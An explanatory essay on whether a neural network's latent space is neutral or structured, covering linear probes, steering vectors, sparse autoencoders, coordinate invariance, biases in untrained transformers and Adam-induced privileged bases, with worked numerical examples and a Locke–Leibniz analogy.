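# Neutral and structured views of a neural network's latent space

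## Latent space and the ways of reading and changing it

A neural network computes its answer in stages, called layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers and puts out another, so the network produces a series of intermediate lists between the input (such as a sentence or a photograph) and the output. The latent space at a given layer is the space of all possible lists at that layer, whether or not any input produces them.

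The neutral view of latent space is that the space itself favours no behaviour and takes whatever shape training or later intervention gives it. The structured view is that a trained network's latent space has a geometry that makes some processing likely and other processing hard. Proponents of both views base their arguments on the same few techniques for reading and altering the space, so those techniques need explaining first.

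### From input to activation

A network contains weights and produces activations. Weights are numbers set during training. They determine what each layer does to the list of numbers it receives, and they don't change after training ends. Activations are the lists of numbers that the layers compute while the network runs. When a chatbot answers two different questions, it uses the same weights both times, but almost every activation differs. An activation is a vector, which means only that the order of its numbers matters and that one can picture it as a point in space or an arrow to that point.

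Nearly all current language models are transformers, a design that handles text as a row of tokens (words or pieces of words). The model first looks up each token in a table and fetches a starting vector for it. Every layer then does two things. An attention block gathers information from the vectors of other tokens, usually the earlier ones, and adds the result to the present token's vector. A feed-forward block then works on that one vector alone and adds its own result. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, write the two steps for layer $l$ as

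$$x^{\text{mid}} = x^{l} + \text{attention}(x^{l}), \qquad x^{l+1} = x^{\text{mid}} + \text{feedforward}(x^{\text{mid}})$$

and leave out a rescaling step that real models also perform. After the last layer, a final map converts the vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the scores become probabilities for what comes next.

The running vector $x$ is the residual stream. At any depth it is the sum of the starting vector and everything the layers so far have added. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. Each layer reads from it and writes back into it, and what a layer writes stays there unless a later layer removes it. The stream has hundreds of dimensions (the numbers in the vector) in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

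The term "latent space" predates its use for language models. In work on image models, it usually means the compressed code inside an autoencoder, a network whose encoder turns an image into a short vector and whose decoder rebuilds the image from that vector. Many image generators work in such a code. *The Latent Space* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses the term for the whole family of spaces that contain the internal states of a language model's layers. The residual stream keeps the same width from the first layer to the last, so unlike an autoencoder's code, it is not a compressed version of anything.

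The two kinds of latent space also result from different training. An image code must allow the image to be reconstructed, and Yu and colleagues credit this requirement for the code's fairly smooth layout, in which points on a line between two encoded pictures decode into plausible in-between pictures. A language model is trained only to predict the next token, with no explicit constraint on the geometry of its activations. Any order in them is therefore a by-product, and researchers cannot assume it exists.

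### Instruments and interventions

A probe is a small classifier trained separately from the network to predict a property of the input from the network's activations. Probes are usually linear. A linear probe multiplies each number in the activation by a coefficient, adds the products and a constant, and gives one label if the total is above zero and the other if it is below. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, compared probes to thermometers because they take a measurement at each layer without influencing the model.

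In the same paper, Alain and Bengio attached probes at successive depths of ResNet-50, an image classifier, and trained each one to name the object in the picture. The error was 94% after the first block of layers and fell almost without interruption to 31% after the last. Each layer gets its information about the picture only from the layer before it, so it can't hold more than that layer did. The probes' error falls because the information becomes easier to extract with a linear rule, and this ease is what a probe measures. Alain and Bengio illustrate the difference with a photograph of a lion beside the same file printed as raw code. The code contains at least as much information, but a person can recognize the lion only in the photograph.

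Unlike a probe, a steering vector changes the activation. The vector $d$ has the same length as the activation $x$ and is added to it during computation, so that $x$ becomes $x + \alpha d$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023) gives a method for finding $d$ that needs no training. The method records the activation at one layer for each of two contrasting prompts, subtracts one from the other, and adds the scaled difference at that layer in later runs. A common refinement, described in *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026), takes the average activation over many prompts that show a trait and subtracts the average over many that lack it.

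The idea came from image generators. Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026) recount in *From Weights to Activations* that early work on these generators showed that moving a latent code along a fixed straight line could change a facial expression in the output without retraining.

Fine-tuning is further training, normally on a much smaller and more specific set of examples than the original training. It changes all the weights or, in methods that need less computation, such as low-rank adaptation (LoRA), trains a small added set. Ostermann and colleagues picture the weights as a landscape, which fine-tuning reshapes, and a single run of the model as a path through it, which steering deflects. Steering can therefore be undone by no longer adding the steering vector, whereas fine-tuning is hard to undo without a copy of the old weights.

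A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers attach to a trained model to break down its activations. It learns a large dictionary of directions and approximates each activation as a sum of a few of them. Its training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises using many directions at once. It needs no labels, so researchers don't have to decide beforehand which concepts to look for. Zhang and colleagues report that the dictionary typically has 16 to 128 times as many entries as the activation has numbers. It is this large because networks seem to store more features than they have neurons, by giving the features directions that are nearly at right angles.

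A manifold is a smooth shape with fewer dimensions than the space that contains it. A curved wire in a room is an example, because one number is enough to specify a position along the wire, although the room has three dimensions. *The World Inside Neural Networks*, an essay from the AI interpretability company Goodfire, describes a small network that researchers trained to predict the next frame in a simulation of a car in a valley. They found that the activations for different positions of the car lay along a curve, with neighbouring positions next to each other. When they fitted a one-dimensional manifold to the curve and moved an activation along it, the car in the predicted frame moved smoothly along the hill.

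### An example in two dimensions

Suppose a network reads film reviews, and that one of its layers has only two numbers, $x$ and $y$. Four reviews produce four activations. The two that praise their film land at (3, 2) and (5, 2). The two that pan it land at (1, 1) and (1, −1). (All the numbers are invented.)

A linear probe with the rule $x + y - 4$ separates the reviews, giving both favourable ones a positive score and both unfavourable ones a negative score. Its boundary is the line $x + y = 4$. Suppose the network's later layers instead compute $x - 2$ and print "recommended" if the result is above zero. The probe and the network then agree on these four reviews, even though the probe weights $x$ and $y$ equally and the network uses only $x$.

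The favourable activations average (4, 2) and the unfavourable ones average (1, 0). The steering vector is the difference, (3, 2). Adding half of it, (1.5, 1), to each unfavourable activation gives the last two rows of the table.

| Review | Activation | Probe: x + y − 4 | Network: x − 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable, first | (3, 2) | 1 | 1 |
| Favourable, second | (5, 2) | 3 | 3 |
| Unfavourable, first | (1, 1) | −2 | −1 |
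| Unfavourable, second | (1, −1) | −4 | −1 |
| Unfavourable, first, after steering | (2.5, 2) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Unfavourable, second, after steering | (2.5, 0) | −1.5 | 0.5 |

The first unfavourable review has crossed the probe's boundary, and the network now recommends the film, although the review's text is unchanged. The network also recommends the film in the second review, but the probe still scores that review as unfavourable. At full strength, the second review's activation would reach (4, 1), and the probe's score would match the network's output again. The two can differ because the probe measures where a point lies relative to its own boundary, which need not be in the same place as the network's.

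Fine-tuning instead changes the maps into or out of the space. It could change the map out of the space by replacing the final rule $x - 2$ with $2 - x$, which would flip every verdict but leave all four points and their probe scores unchanged. It could also change the map into the space, for instance by making the preceding layer add (3, 2) to all its outputs. All four points would then shift, and the network would recommend all four films. A steering vector applied at full strength to every input would have the same effect, so the two methods are less distinct than the landscape picture suggests. In a real network, fine-tuning usually changes many maps at once, some before any given layer and some after it.

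Real experiments follow the same pattern with longer lists. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) takes a probe and a steering vector from the same position in the text, just as the model begins its answer. It adds the vector at layer 40, where the probe is already accurate and half the network remains to respond to the change. It builds the vector from 50 of the 100 test items and tests it on the other 50, with a run at strength zero as the control.

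### What the example took for granted

Both tools worked in the example because of how the points were arranged. Suppose the favourable reviews were instead at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and the unfavourable ones at (1, −1) and (−1, 1). No straight line would separate the two groups, so every linear probe would fail. Both groups would average (0, 0), so the steering vector would be zero and have no effect. The two numbers would still contain the information, because their product is positive for favourable reviews and negative for unfavourable ones. A later layer could learn to compute that product.

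The evidence so far favours the structured view, but a probe's success is weaker evidence than it looks, because a few points are easy to separate in a space with many dimensions. A line could not separate the four points in the plane in the last example, but in a space of 1,600 dimensions (the width of GPT-2-XL, an older language model), a linear probe can split any 1,601 points into any two groups, barring special alignments among them. A probe therefore has to be tested on examples it did not train on. Even then, its success may be partly due to the probe itself. *On the data requirements of probing* (2022) reports the concern that a large probe can learn the task by itself, in which case a high score is weak evidence about the network.

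A network's layers can help a probe even before training. Alain and Bengio also put probes on a small network for recognising handwritten digits while its weights were still random. The random layers alone reduced the probes' error from 8% to 2%. Some useful structure therefore comes from the data and the architecture, so anyone who credits training with a structure has to show an improvement over the untrained network.

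Steering a transformer by adding a vector to its residual stream often works, but *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear*, a short technical note, argues that the architecture does not guarantee this. Although each layer adds its result to the stream, every layer after the intervention responds non-linearly to the altered vector, so the final effect need not have a simple relation to the vector added. On this account, the frequent success of steering is an experimental finding about trained models. Ostermann and colleagues go further and hold that steering depends on meaningful structure in the model's representations.

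The film-review network's latent space had structure because the example needed it, but nobody arranges the points in a real network. When a probe separates two kinds of input in a real network, and a vector moves an activation from one kind to the other, does their success depend on structure that was already in the space?

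## What "neutral" and "structured" can mean

Whether probes and steering vectors work because of structure already in the latent space depends on what counts as structure. The neutral and structured views each combine several claims that can be true or false independently.

### The two views at their strongest

The best case for the neutral view is mathematical. A space of lists of $n$ numbers has no preferred direction or region, and rotating its axes leaves it the same. Any pattern that activations form in it comes from the weights, which further training can change. On this view, if a model resists learning a behaviour, the resistance comes from the weights and not from the latent space.

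Hardly anyone defends the neutral view explicitly, but researchers usually adopt it as an assumption of their methods. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) point out in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* that linear steering assumes a Euclidean geometry, meaning a flat space with ordinary straight-line distances. The method adds the same vector wherever the activation is, as if every region were equally suited to it and a step of a given length represented the same change everywhere. Yet researchers usually justify linear steering with the linear representation hypothesis, which is itself a claim about structure. It holds that a network encodes concepts as directions and the strength of a concept as distance along its direction.

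In *Transformers Are Born Biased*, Li, Tong and colleagues (2026) reject a similar assumption about untrained networks. The assumption, which they describe as common, is that a network with random weights is a blank slate and gets all its preferences from data. Their evidence is described below.

The structured view starts from the trained network instead of the bare space. Goodfire's researchers argue that the geometry comes from the world through the training data. Nearby months appear in similar contexts, so a network that has to predict text with a limited number of weights arranges the months in a circle, and its later layers compute with that arrangement. In their car simulation, straight paths between two activations crossed regions where the predicted picture became garbled. Some paths ran into the activation for a third position, and the car jumped there. They conclude that a steering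 vector, such as one for truthfulness, should work well if the geometry of the concept is linear, and otherwise will do nothing or make the model incoherent.

Put this way, the two views are compatible, because the space itself can be featureless even if a trained network uses only a small, oddly shaped part of it. They differ on what this means for someone who wants to change the network's behaviour.

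*Alignment Is Not a Fence — It's Terrain*, a forum post written with AI assistance by someone with no coding background, takes the structured view further. It pictures a language model as a landscape of valleys and ridges, text generation as water running downhill, and alignment training as reshaping ground that already slopes. The author compared the entropy of three small models (how uncertain each is about the next token) on 50 prompts. The entropy gap between safe and risky prompts was statistically significant in the two models the author classes as aligned, but not in GPT-2, which had no safety training (p = 0.41). The author concludes that alignment amplifies an existing slope, but a non-significant gap in GPT-2 is poor evidence that the slope existed before alignment. The models also differ in size and origin, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of alignment. The post is useful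 as a clear statement of the terrain metaphor, but it should count as informal argument.

### Blank paper and veined marble

Philosophers had a similar dispute about human minds. Locke, in *Essay Concerning Human Understanding* (1690), asked readers to suppose the mind to be "white paper, void of all characters". Experience then supplies everything written on it, through the senses or through the mind's observation of its own operations. Leibniz finished a book-length reply at about the time Locke died. Bennett, in *Leibniz's New Essays*, explains that Leibniz left it unpublished partly because he had hoped Locke would answer it.

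In *New Essays on Human Understanding*, Leibniz compares two blocks of marble. One is uniform and, in Bennett's modernised text, "entirely neutral" as to whether it takes the shape of Hercules or some other shape. The other has veins that mark out Hercules. A sculptor would still have to expose the veins and polish them, but this block is more inclined to take that shape. Leibniz thinks ideas are innate in the same way, as dispositions and tendencies.

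Locke and Leibniz disagreed less than their images suggest. In an earlier chapter of the *Essay*, *No Innate Practical Principles*, Locke grants that there are "natural tendencies imprinted on the minds of men", such as the desire for happiness, and denies only that these are innate knowledge. Leibniz suspected that Locke basically agreed with him, and said that no page or surface is perfectly uniform.

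Their examples also illustrate two meanings of "tendency". Veins make Hercules easier to carve, but the uncarved block isn't a statue of Hercules. Locke's desire for happiness, however, is always active. Similarly, a network might easily learn a behaviour it has never shown, or it might show a behaviour before anyone trains it to.

The comparison fails for neural networks on the question of where structure comes from. Locke and Leibniz disagreed about what a mind has before experience, but Goodfire's researchers attribute a network's geometry to its training data, the nearest thing it has to experience. They therefore side with Locke about the origin of structure and with Leibniz about its form. Leibniz was also concerned with necessary truths, such as those of arithmetic, which he thought no number of examples could establish. A network's inclinations are not guaranteed to be true. The marble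 analogy is also misleading because the sculptor cuts the same block that contains the veins. In a network, training changes the weights, while the shapes researchers describe are formed by activations.

### The charge of folk theory

Newer metaphors have also led to mistakes. CTPwiki's *Latent space*, an entry on image generators, recommends thinking of the space as a map and calls a model's latent space "finite and therefore biased". Finiteness doesn't imply bias, since a fair die has only six faces and is unbiased. The entry also says that retrained models keep many features of their base model, which is a claim about behaviour that needs testing whether or not one pictures a map.

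Schaerf (2025), in *The Evolving Nature of Latent Spaces*, argues that such metaphors risk becoming "folk theories", popular pictures that have come loose from the machinery they once described. The usual picture of latent space comes from two older kinds of image generator, generative adversarial networks and variational autoencoders, in which one short vector determines the whole image. Schaerf finds four assumptions in it:

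- Density: every point decodes into a sensible image.
- Smoothness: nearby points give similar images.
- Organisation: distances match the similarities that people see, and points in between give mixtures.
- Relevance: changing the vector noticeably changes the image.

Diffusion models, which make an image by removing noise in many steps, have several candidate latent spaces, and Schaerf finds none that meets all four conditions. The starting noise is dense, but moving through it soon produces a completely different picture. The space of text prompts is fairly dense and smooth, yet a point between the prompts for a dog and for an astronomer riding a horse produced the interior of a room. Schaerf also generated two images in parallel and inserted one image's internal state into the other, one layer at a time. Some layers carried over the composition, others the content, and others the colours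 and surface details, but which layers affected which features varied from model to model.

Schaerf's examples are all images, but the criticism also applies to both views of language models. Researchers who use linear steering assume the space is dense when they expect every point they reach to produce sensible text. Supporters of the structured view assume the space is organised when they treat closeness between activations as closeness in meaning. Either assumption may be true of a particular model, but researchers have to check it for that model.

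### Five claims and their tests

Splitting "neutral" into separate claims makes it possible to test them. The table gives the neutral version of each.

| Neutral claim | Test | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| No direction is special | Measure the angles between activations for unrelated inputs, and their spread in each direction | Activations lean the same way, or spread much further in some directions |
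| Activations fill the space evenly | Compare the gaps between neighbouring activations with those in a featureless random cloud | Clusters, curves or empty regions |
| Equal displacements have equal effects | Move activations by the same distance from many points and in many directions, and measure the change in output | The change depends on place or direction |
| Any behaviour is equally easy to train in | Train copies of a network on different behaviours of matched difficulty, and count the examples each one needs | Some behaviours need far more examples |
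| No behaviour is the default | Feed in inputs that carry no information, and count the outputs | Some outputs appear far more often than chance predicts |

The usual measure of the angle between two vectors is its cosine, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Random directions in a space with many dimensions are nearly at right angles. In $n$ dimensions, their cosine is typically within about $1/\sqrt{n}$ of zero, or 0.036 for the 768 dimensions of a small GPT-2. An average cosine of 0.1 would therefore be a large departure from neutrality.

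For the displacement test, the output is a list of probabilities, and the experimenter needs a way to compare two such lists. Wurgaft and colleagues use the Hellinger distance,

$$d(p,q) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2}}\,\lVert \sqrt{p} - \sqrt{q} \rVert$$

which takes the square root of every probability and then measures ordinary distance. It is 0 when the two lists are identical and 1 when they have no outcome in common.

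The training test is the hardest to run fairly. A network needs more examples to learn to translate a sentence than to copy it, whatever its latent space is like. One remedy is to compare how fast two networks learn the same behaviour. If one learns it unusually fast and the other doesn't, the difficulty of the task can't be the reason.

A network can pass one of these tests and fail another. Many current language models use RMS normalisation, which divides an activation vector by the root mean square of its $n$ entries. Before training adjusts the scale factors in this step, every output vector has length $\sqrt{n}$. These vectors could point in all directions equally often and still all lie on the surface of a sphere, with none inside it.

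Another combination would arise if the film-review network's activations filled a disc evenly. The network would still compute $x - 2$, so a step along $x$ would change its score but an equal step along $y$ would not.

A network with no default can also be hard to train. For example, a classifier that receives only the average brightness of each picture might sort pictures evenly between two labels, and so have no default. But no amount of training could teach it to tell left-pointing arrows from right-pointing ones, because a picture and its mirror image are equally bright.

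Goodfire's essay calls the evidence for curved shapes inside networks abundant and undeniable. If that is right, activations don't fill the space evenly. But the evidence doesn't yet show which behaviours are easy to train in or which are defaults.

### Topology, geometry and dynamics

Supporters of the structured view also use "shape" for different things. Wurgaft and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B, a language model from Meta, questions such as which day comes four days after Monday. They averaged the activations for each answer and fitted a smooth curve through the averages. The seven days formed a loop. For questions about people's ages, the curve had two ends.

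A loop and an open curve differ in topology, which covers the properties that survive stretching and bending without cutting or gluing. A loop squashed into an oval is still a loop. Geometry covers distances and angles, which stretching changes. In the ages task, the straight-line distance between two activations correlated only weakly with the distance between the corresponding outputs ($r = 0.36$), whereas distance along the curve tracked it almost perfectly ($r = 0.999$). This mismatch is geometric, because straightening the curve would remove it without changing the topology. The weekday loop cannot be straightened without cutting it, which would change its topology.

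Dynamics requires a rule that takes a process from its present state to the next one, and neither a loop nor an open curve comes with such a rule. Suppose a state moves around the weekday loop and $\theta$ is its angle from Monday. One rule might add 10° to $\theta$ at every step, so that the state cycles through the week forever. Another might subtract 10°, so that it cycles backwards. A third might move the state a tenth of the way back to Monday by the shorter route at every step, so that it settles there from almost any starting point. These rules give different tendencies on the same loop, so a tendency is not a topological property.

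Topology rules out some dynamics but doesn't determine which of the remaining ones occurs. Any continuous rule that keeps the state on a curve with two ends leaves at least one point fixed, whereas the 10° rule moves every point on a loop.

Special directions and uneven filling are therefore geometric. Ease of training and default behaviour involve dynamics, because training changes the weights step by step and a language model generates text one token at a time. The terrain metaphor conflates geometry with dynamics. Water flows down a hill because of gravity, and a network needs some counterpart to gravity before its shape can imply a direction of movement. The forum post reports how entropies and activations are distributed, which doesn't establish a flow.

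### A network before training

A freshly initialised network is a good test case because its random weights contain nothing learned from data. Li and colleagues gave 2,000 sequences of random tokens to a small untrained GPT-2 and recorded which token it rated most likely to come next. The most frequently predicted token came up 58.5 times as often as the random baseline, whereas a network with no default would have spread its predictions thinly across the vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. In an untrained GPT-2 with 1.2 billion weights, one token accounted for 10.2% of the predictions on long sequences. Changing the random seed, the number used to generate the initial weights, changed which token was predicted most often.

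The size of the effect depends heavily on the architecture. In a small untrained LLaMA-2, the most frequently predicted token made up only 0.06% to 0.09% of the predictions, or six to nine sequences in 10,000. Chance alone would produce a top count of four or five. Li and colleagues overstate their results when they describe the preference as robust across architectures, and the weak result is for the design closer to current models.

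In GPT-2, the favourite token results from a special direction. When the inputs were random vectors, the average cosine between final activations for unrelated inputs was 0.46, whereas it would be zero in a neutral space. The average was about 0.0001 with only attention blocks and 0.25 with only feed-forward blocks, so the feed-forward blocks start the effect and attention amplifies it.

The cause is a function inside the feed-forward block that treats positive and negative numbers differently. The simplest such function is ReLU, which replaces every negative number with zero. Take two unrelated inputs whose numbers, before ReLU, are independent draws from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. After ReLU their average is $1/\sqrt{2\pi}$. The average product of two corresponding numbers is the square of that, $1/(2\pi)$, and the average square of a single number is $1/2$. In a wide layer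 the expected cosine is the ratio of the two:

$$\frac{1/(2\pi)}{1/2} = \frac{1}{\pi} \approx 0.32$$

The two vectors started at right angles, and one layer made their cosine positive. Li and colleagues prove that the cosine approaches 1 with more such layers. With tanh, which treats positive and negative numbers symmetrically, it stays at zero. The proof covers simplified blocks. In a real transformer, the cosine grows more slowly because each block adds its result to the old vector instead of replacing it.

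Attention amplifies the lean by averaging. In an untrained network, an attention block gives nearly equal weight to every token it can attend to. An average over $T$ tokens keeps what their vectors share and shrinks the rest, which raises the expected cosine from $1/\pi$ to $T/(T + \pi - 1)$. For 128 tokens that is 0.98, which matches the simulation.

So the untrained GPT-2 has a special direction and a default output, and its activations do not spread evenly around the origin. This is a modest kind of structure, because cosines depend on where the origin is. A perfectly round cloud of points centred away from the origin would also give a high average cosine.

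Li and colleagues did not test displacements, but at the last layer the architecture alone gives equal displacements different effects, even with random weights. A transformer normalises the length of the final activation before it scores the vocabulary, so doubling the activation leaves the scores practically unchanged, while an equally long step in another direction generally changes them.

The evidence on ease of training is less direct. *Neural Redshift* (Teney and Hartmann, 2024) examined the functions computed by networks with random weights and found that some levels of complexity were far more common than others. The bias towards simple functions depends on components such as ReLU, residual connections and layer normalisation, and other designs can favour any level of complexity. These results make it unlikely that all functions are equally easy to learn, although training doesn't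 necessarily find a function quickly just because many weight settings compute it.

A classifier's default can depend heavily on its design. Francazi, Lucchi and Baity-Jesi (2023), in *Initial Guessing Bias*, showed mathematically that an untrained network can put every input in the same class. Francazi, Lucchi and colleagues (2025), in *Where You Place the Norm Matters*, attribute this to the activations drifting away from the origin together. The boundary between the classes starts near the origin, so the activations all end up on one side of it. They call this starting state prejudiced, and call a starting state neutral if the predictions divide about equally between the classes. In their experiments, normalising after ReLU consistently gave neutral starts, while normalising before it often gave prejudiced ones.

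"Neutral" in this sense means only that no class is the default. A ReLU network that divides its guesses evenly may still have the complexity bias that Teney and Hartmann found. The word can also describe the recipe for making networks rather than each network made from it. Over many random seeds, each class is the most common guess equally often, although a given network may guess one class much more than the others.

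Defaults also affect what a network learns first. Francazi and colleagues trained ReLU networks on balanced synthetic data and compared neutral with prejudiced starts. After a prejudiced start, accuracy on the two classes diverged and stayed apart through early training. Initial biases may last much longer in language models. Li and colleagues report that enough of these biases remains after extensive training to distinguish two models that differ only in their random seed. Some of the structure in a trained network can therefore predate training.

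## Whether distances belong to the space or to the network that reads it

Most tests for structure in a latent space use angles or distances between activations. The average cosine of 0.46 in an untrained GPT-2, for instance, is evidence against neutrality only if those angles are a fact about the network. The best argument for the neutral view is that they are a convention, like the choice between miles and kilometres, because anyone can change them without changing the network's outputs.

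### The argument from re-coordination

The argument has four steps:

1. Replace every activation $h$ at some layer with $Ah$, where $A$ is an invertible matrix (a linear change of coordinates that one can undo). In practice this means multiplying the weights that produce $h$ by $A$.
2. If the next layer computes $Wh$, replace its weights $W$ with $WA^{-1}$. Since $(WA^{-1})(Ah) = Wh$, every output stays the same.
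3. If two networks give the same output for every input, any difference between them is only a difference of description.
4. $A$ generally changes lengths and angles. Lengths and angles therefore belong to the description, and the space has no geometry of its own.

Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, apply this reasoning to language models. Every block reads from and writes to the residual stream through linear maps, so one could change the stream's coordinates, adjust those maps to match, and leave the network's function unchanged.

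A small example shows how much can change. The activations $h_1 = (1, 0)$ and $h_2 = (0, 1)$ are at right angles. Let the readout $W$ double the first number and keep the second, and let

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad A^{-1} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad WA^{-1} = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & -2 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

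| | Original | Re-coordinated |
|---|---|---|
| First activation | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Second activation | (0, 1) | (1, 1) |
| Output for the first | (2, 0) | (2, 0) |
| Output for the second | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| Cosine between the activations | 0 | 0.71 |
| Distance between the activations | 1.41 | 1 |

If the top right entry of $A$ were 10 instead of 1, the cosine would be 0.995, and the outputs would still be the same.

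This freedom affects recommender systems that learn a vector for each user and each item and predict a user's interest in an item from the dot product of the two vectors. Stretching an axis of the user vectors and shrinking the same axis of the item vectors by the same factor leaves every prediction unchanged but can change the cosine between two items. Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, therefore warn that the common practice of comparing items by cosine can give arbitrary results.

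### What survives a change of coordinates

Even in its strongest form, the argument leaves some structure. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, sort common measurements by which changes of coordinates leave them unchanged. The table gives the main cases, counting reflections as rotations.

| Permitted changes | What stays the same | What can change |
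|---|---|---|
| Any invertible matrix, plus a shift | The dimension of a subspace, and which points lie on a common line | Angles, nearest neighbours, lengths |
| Rotation, uniform rescaling and a shift | Also angles between directions, nearest neighbours and ratios of distances | Absolute distances |
| Rotation and a shift | Also absolute distances and the length of a steering vector | The individual coordinates |

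The loop of weekdays in Llama 3.1 8B would remain a loop, because an invertible matrix can't break it. Linear probes would also still work. If $w$ is the list of a probe's coefficients, the list $(A^{-1})^\top w$ gives every activation the same score as before (the symbol $\top$ means swapping a matrix's rows and columns). A probe's success therefore doesn't depend on the choice of coordinates. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theory about language models, describes a similar theorem. Under certain conditions, linear properties hold either in all models that have the same output distribution or in none of them.

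Probes and steering vectors, however, transform differently. Suppose that in the example a probe's coefficients and a steering vector are both (1, 0). After the change of coordinates, the steering vector is still (1, 0), but the probe's coefficients must become (1, −1) to give the same scores, so the cosine between the two drops from 1 to 0.71. Yao and colleagues prove that no conversion between the two kinds of vector works in all coordinates, so anyone who compares them by cosine assumes a geometry. Researchers often make this comparison, and some add a probe's coefficients directly to an activation as a steering vector.

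### What normalisation rules out

In *In Defense of Cosine Similarity*, Bouhsine (2026) responds to the warning about recommender systems by arguing that the fault lies in how people train them. If training forces every item vector to have length 1, stretching an axis will generally break that rule, which removes the freedom to stretch axes arbitrarily. Rescaling the vectors to length 1 after training doesn't help, because the arbitrary stretch is already in them. Bouhsine is right on this point, but one of the paper's illustrations is wrong. It applies the same change to two item vectors, stretching one axis and shrinking the other, and claims that their product stays the same, but only the product of a user vector and an item vector does.

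Transformers have a similar constraint. RMS normalisation, which comes before each block, divides an activation by its ordinary length (up to a constant factor), and $A$ doesn't preserve length. Suppose the network in the example normalises before the readout. The activation (0, 1) is normalised to (0, 1.41), and the readout gives (0, 1.41). Its re-coordinated version, (1, 1), already has a root mean square of 1, so normalisation leaves it unchanged and the adjusted readout gives (0, 1) instead. Other readout weights would restore the outputs for $h_1$ and $h_2$, but then a third activation, originally at (1, 1), would give (1.26, 0.89) instead of (2, 1).

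Rotations do pass through this step, because they leave lengths unchanged. *SliceGPT* (Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues, 2024) proves that the whole residual stream of a transformer with RMS normalisation can be rotated without changing any output. *ARO* (2026), a paper on training algorithms, points out that all the matrices that read from or write to the stream must be rotated together. Ashkboos and colleagues used this result to compress models. They rotated activations to align the main directions of variation with the coordinate axes, then deleted the coordinates that varied least. This removed up to 25% of the parameters of LLaMA-2 70B while keeping 99% of its performance on the tasks they tested.

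Normalisation also cancels any multiplication of the entire stream by one positive number. The permitted changes in the residual stream are therefore roughly those in the middle row of the table, but without the shift, because normalisation uses length measured from the origin. These changes preserve angles and ratios of lengths. Step 2 of the argument assumed that the next layer applies only a linear map, which is false in the residual stream.

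Older models such as GPT-2 need one more correction, because cosines between their activations mean little until one subtracts the average of each activation's entries. These models use layer normalisation, which also subtracts this average. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that this singles out the direction in which all entries are equal. Layer normalisation removes anything along that direction before the next block can use it. Adding 100 to every entry of every starting vector would therefore push all the cosines in the stream towards 1 without affecting the outputs.

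Any invertible linear change of coordinates is again possible wherever one linear map feeds another with no normalisation between them. An attention block computes a query and a key for each token, and the product of one token's query with another's key determines how much the first token attends to the second. Yao and colleagues show that one can multiply all the keys in an attention head by any invertible matrix and compensate in the queries. Many models also rotate queries and keys according to the token's position in the text. In those models, the only free changes are rotating and rescaling each pair of coordinates separately, but these still alter cosines.

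KeyDiff saves memory by discarding stored keys according to their cosine similarity to one another. Two copies of a model that compute the same function could discard different tokens, because the cosines between their keys can differ. Yao and colleagues dispute that these cosines can explain why KeyDiff works, but they don't dispute that it works.

A supporter of the structured view could object that a trained model has one set of weights, and that the angles in its latent space are facts about those weights even if other weights would do the same job. Yao and colleagues grant this, but they hold that such a geometry describes only a single training run until someone shows that it recurs across random seeds and other runs.

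### Axes that training singles out

If rotating the residual stream and adjusting the weights to match leaves the network's output unchanged, the stream's coordinate axes should be no more important than any other directions. In practice some are, and Elhage and colleagues investigated why. Tim Dettmers had reported that a few coordinates in large transformers take values up to 20 times larger than those of any other coordinate. In a model with 200 million parameters and 1,280 coordinates, Elhage and colleagues found 20 to 60 outlier coordinates at a typical layer. Researchers call coordinate axes that stand out like this a privileged basis.

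The main measure was kurtosis, which describes how heavy a distribution's tails are. A feature that points in a random direction is spread over many coordinates, so the entries of an activation built from such features should follow a bell curve, with a kurtosis of 3. The measured values were far higher. Randomly rotating the same activations brought the kurtosis to almost exactly 3, so the extreme values in the original activations were lined up with the axes.

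Elhage and colleagues then tested possible causes. A version of the model with a normalisation step unaffected by rotation had tails at least as heavy. Rotating the trained model's weights barely changed its prediction error, which made rounding errors an unlikely cause. When they trained a model with a fixed random rotation between the residual stream and the blocks, the outliers appeared in the coordinates the blocks used for computing but not in the stream's own coordinates. This left Adam, the usual training algorithm, which adjusts the step size separately for each weight, as the suspected cause, though they did not claim to have proved it.

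Later work strengthened the evidence that Adam causes a privileged basis. In *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, Caples and Neuhaus trained a model with 12 million parameters on simple children's stories, once with Adam and once with stochastic gradient descent, which moves all the weights in proportion to the gradient. The excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3) rose above 100 with Adam but stayed near zero with stochastic gradient descent, which took about 16 times as many steps to reach the same error. This is strong evidence for a small model, but it doesn't show that Adam is the only cause in large ones.

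*The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (Singh, 2026) explains why Adam's path depends on the coordinates. Adam divides each weight's step by an estimate of that weight's typical gradient size, so its first step is about the same size for every weight with a nonzero gradient. If the gradient is (4, 3), the first step is parallel to (1, 1). If the coordinates are rotated so that the same gradient is (5, 0), the first step is parallel to the gradient.

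Singh tested this with pairs of transformers that differed only by a rotation of their queries and keys, so both computed the same function at the start. Under plain gradient descent, they continued to compute the same function. Under Adam, they diverged at the first step, about 10,000 times as much as a control pair that differed only by a tiny random perturbation. By the end of training, the matrices that determine their attention scores differed by 56%.

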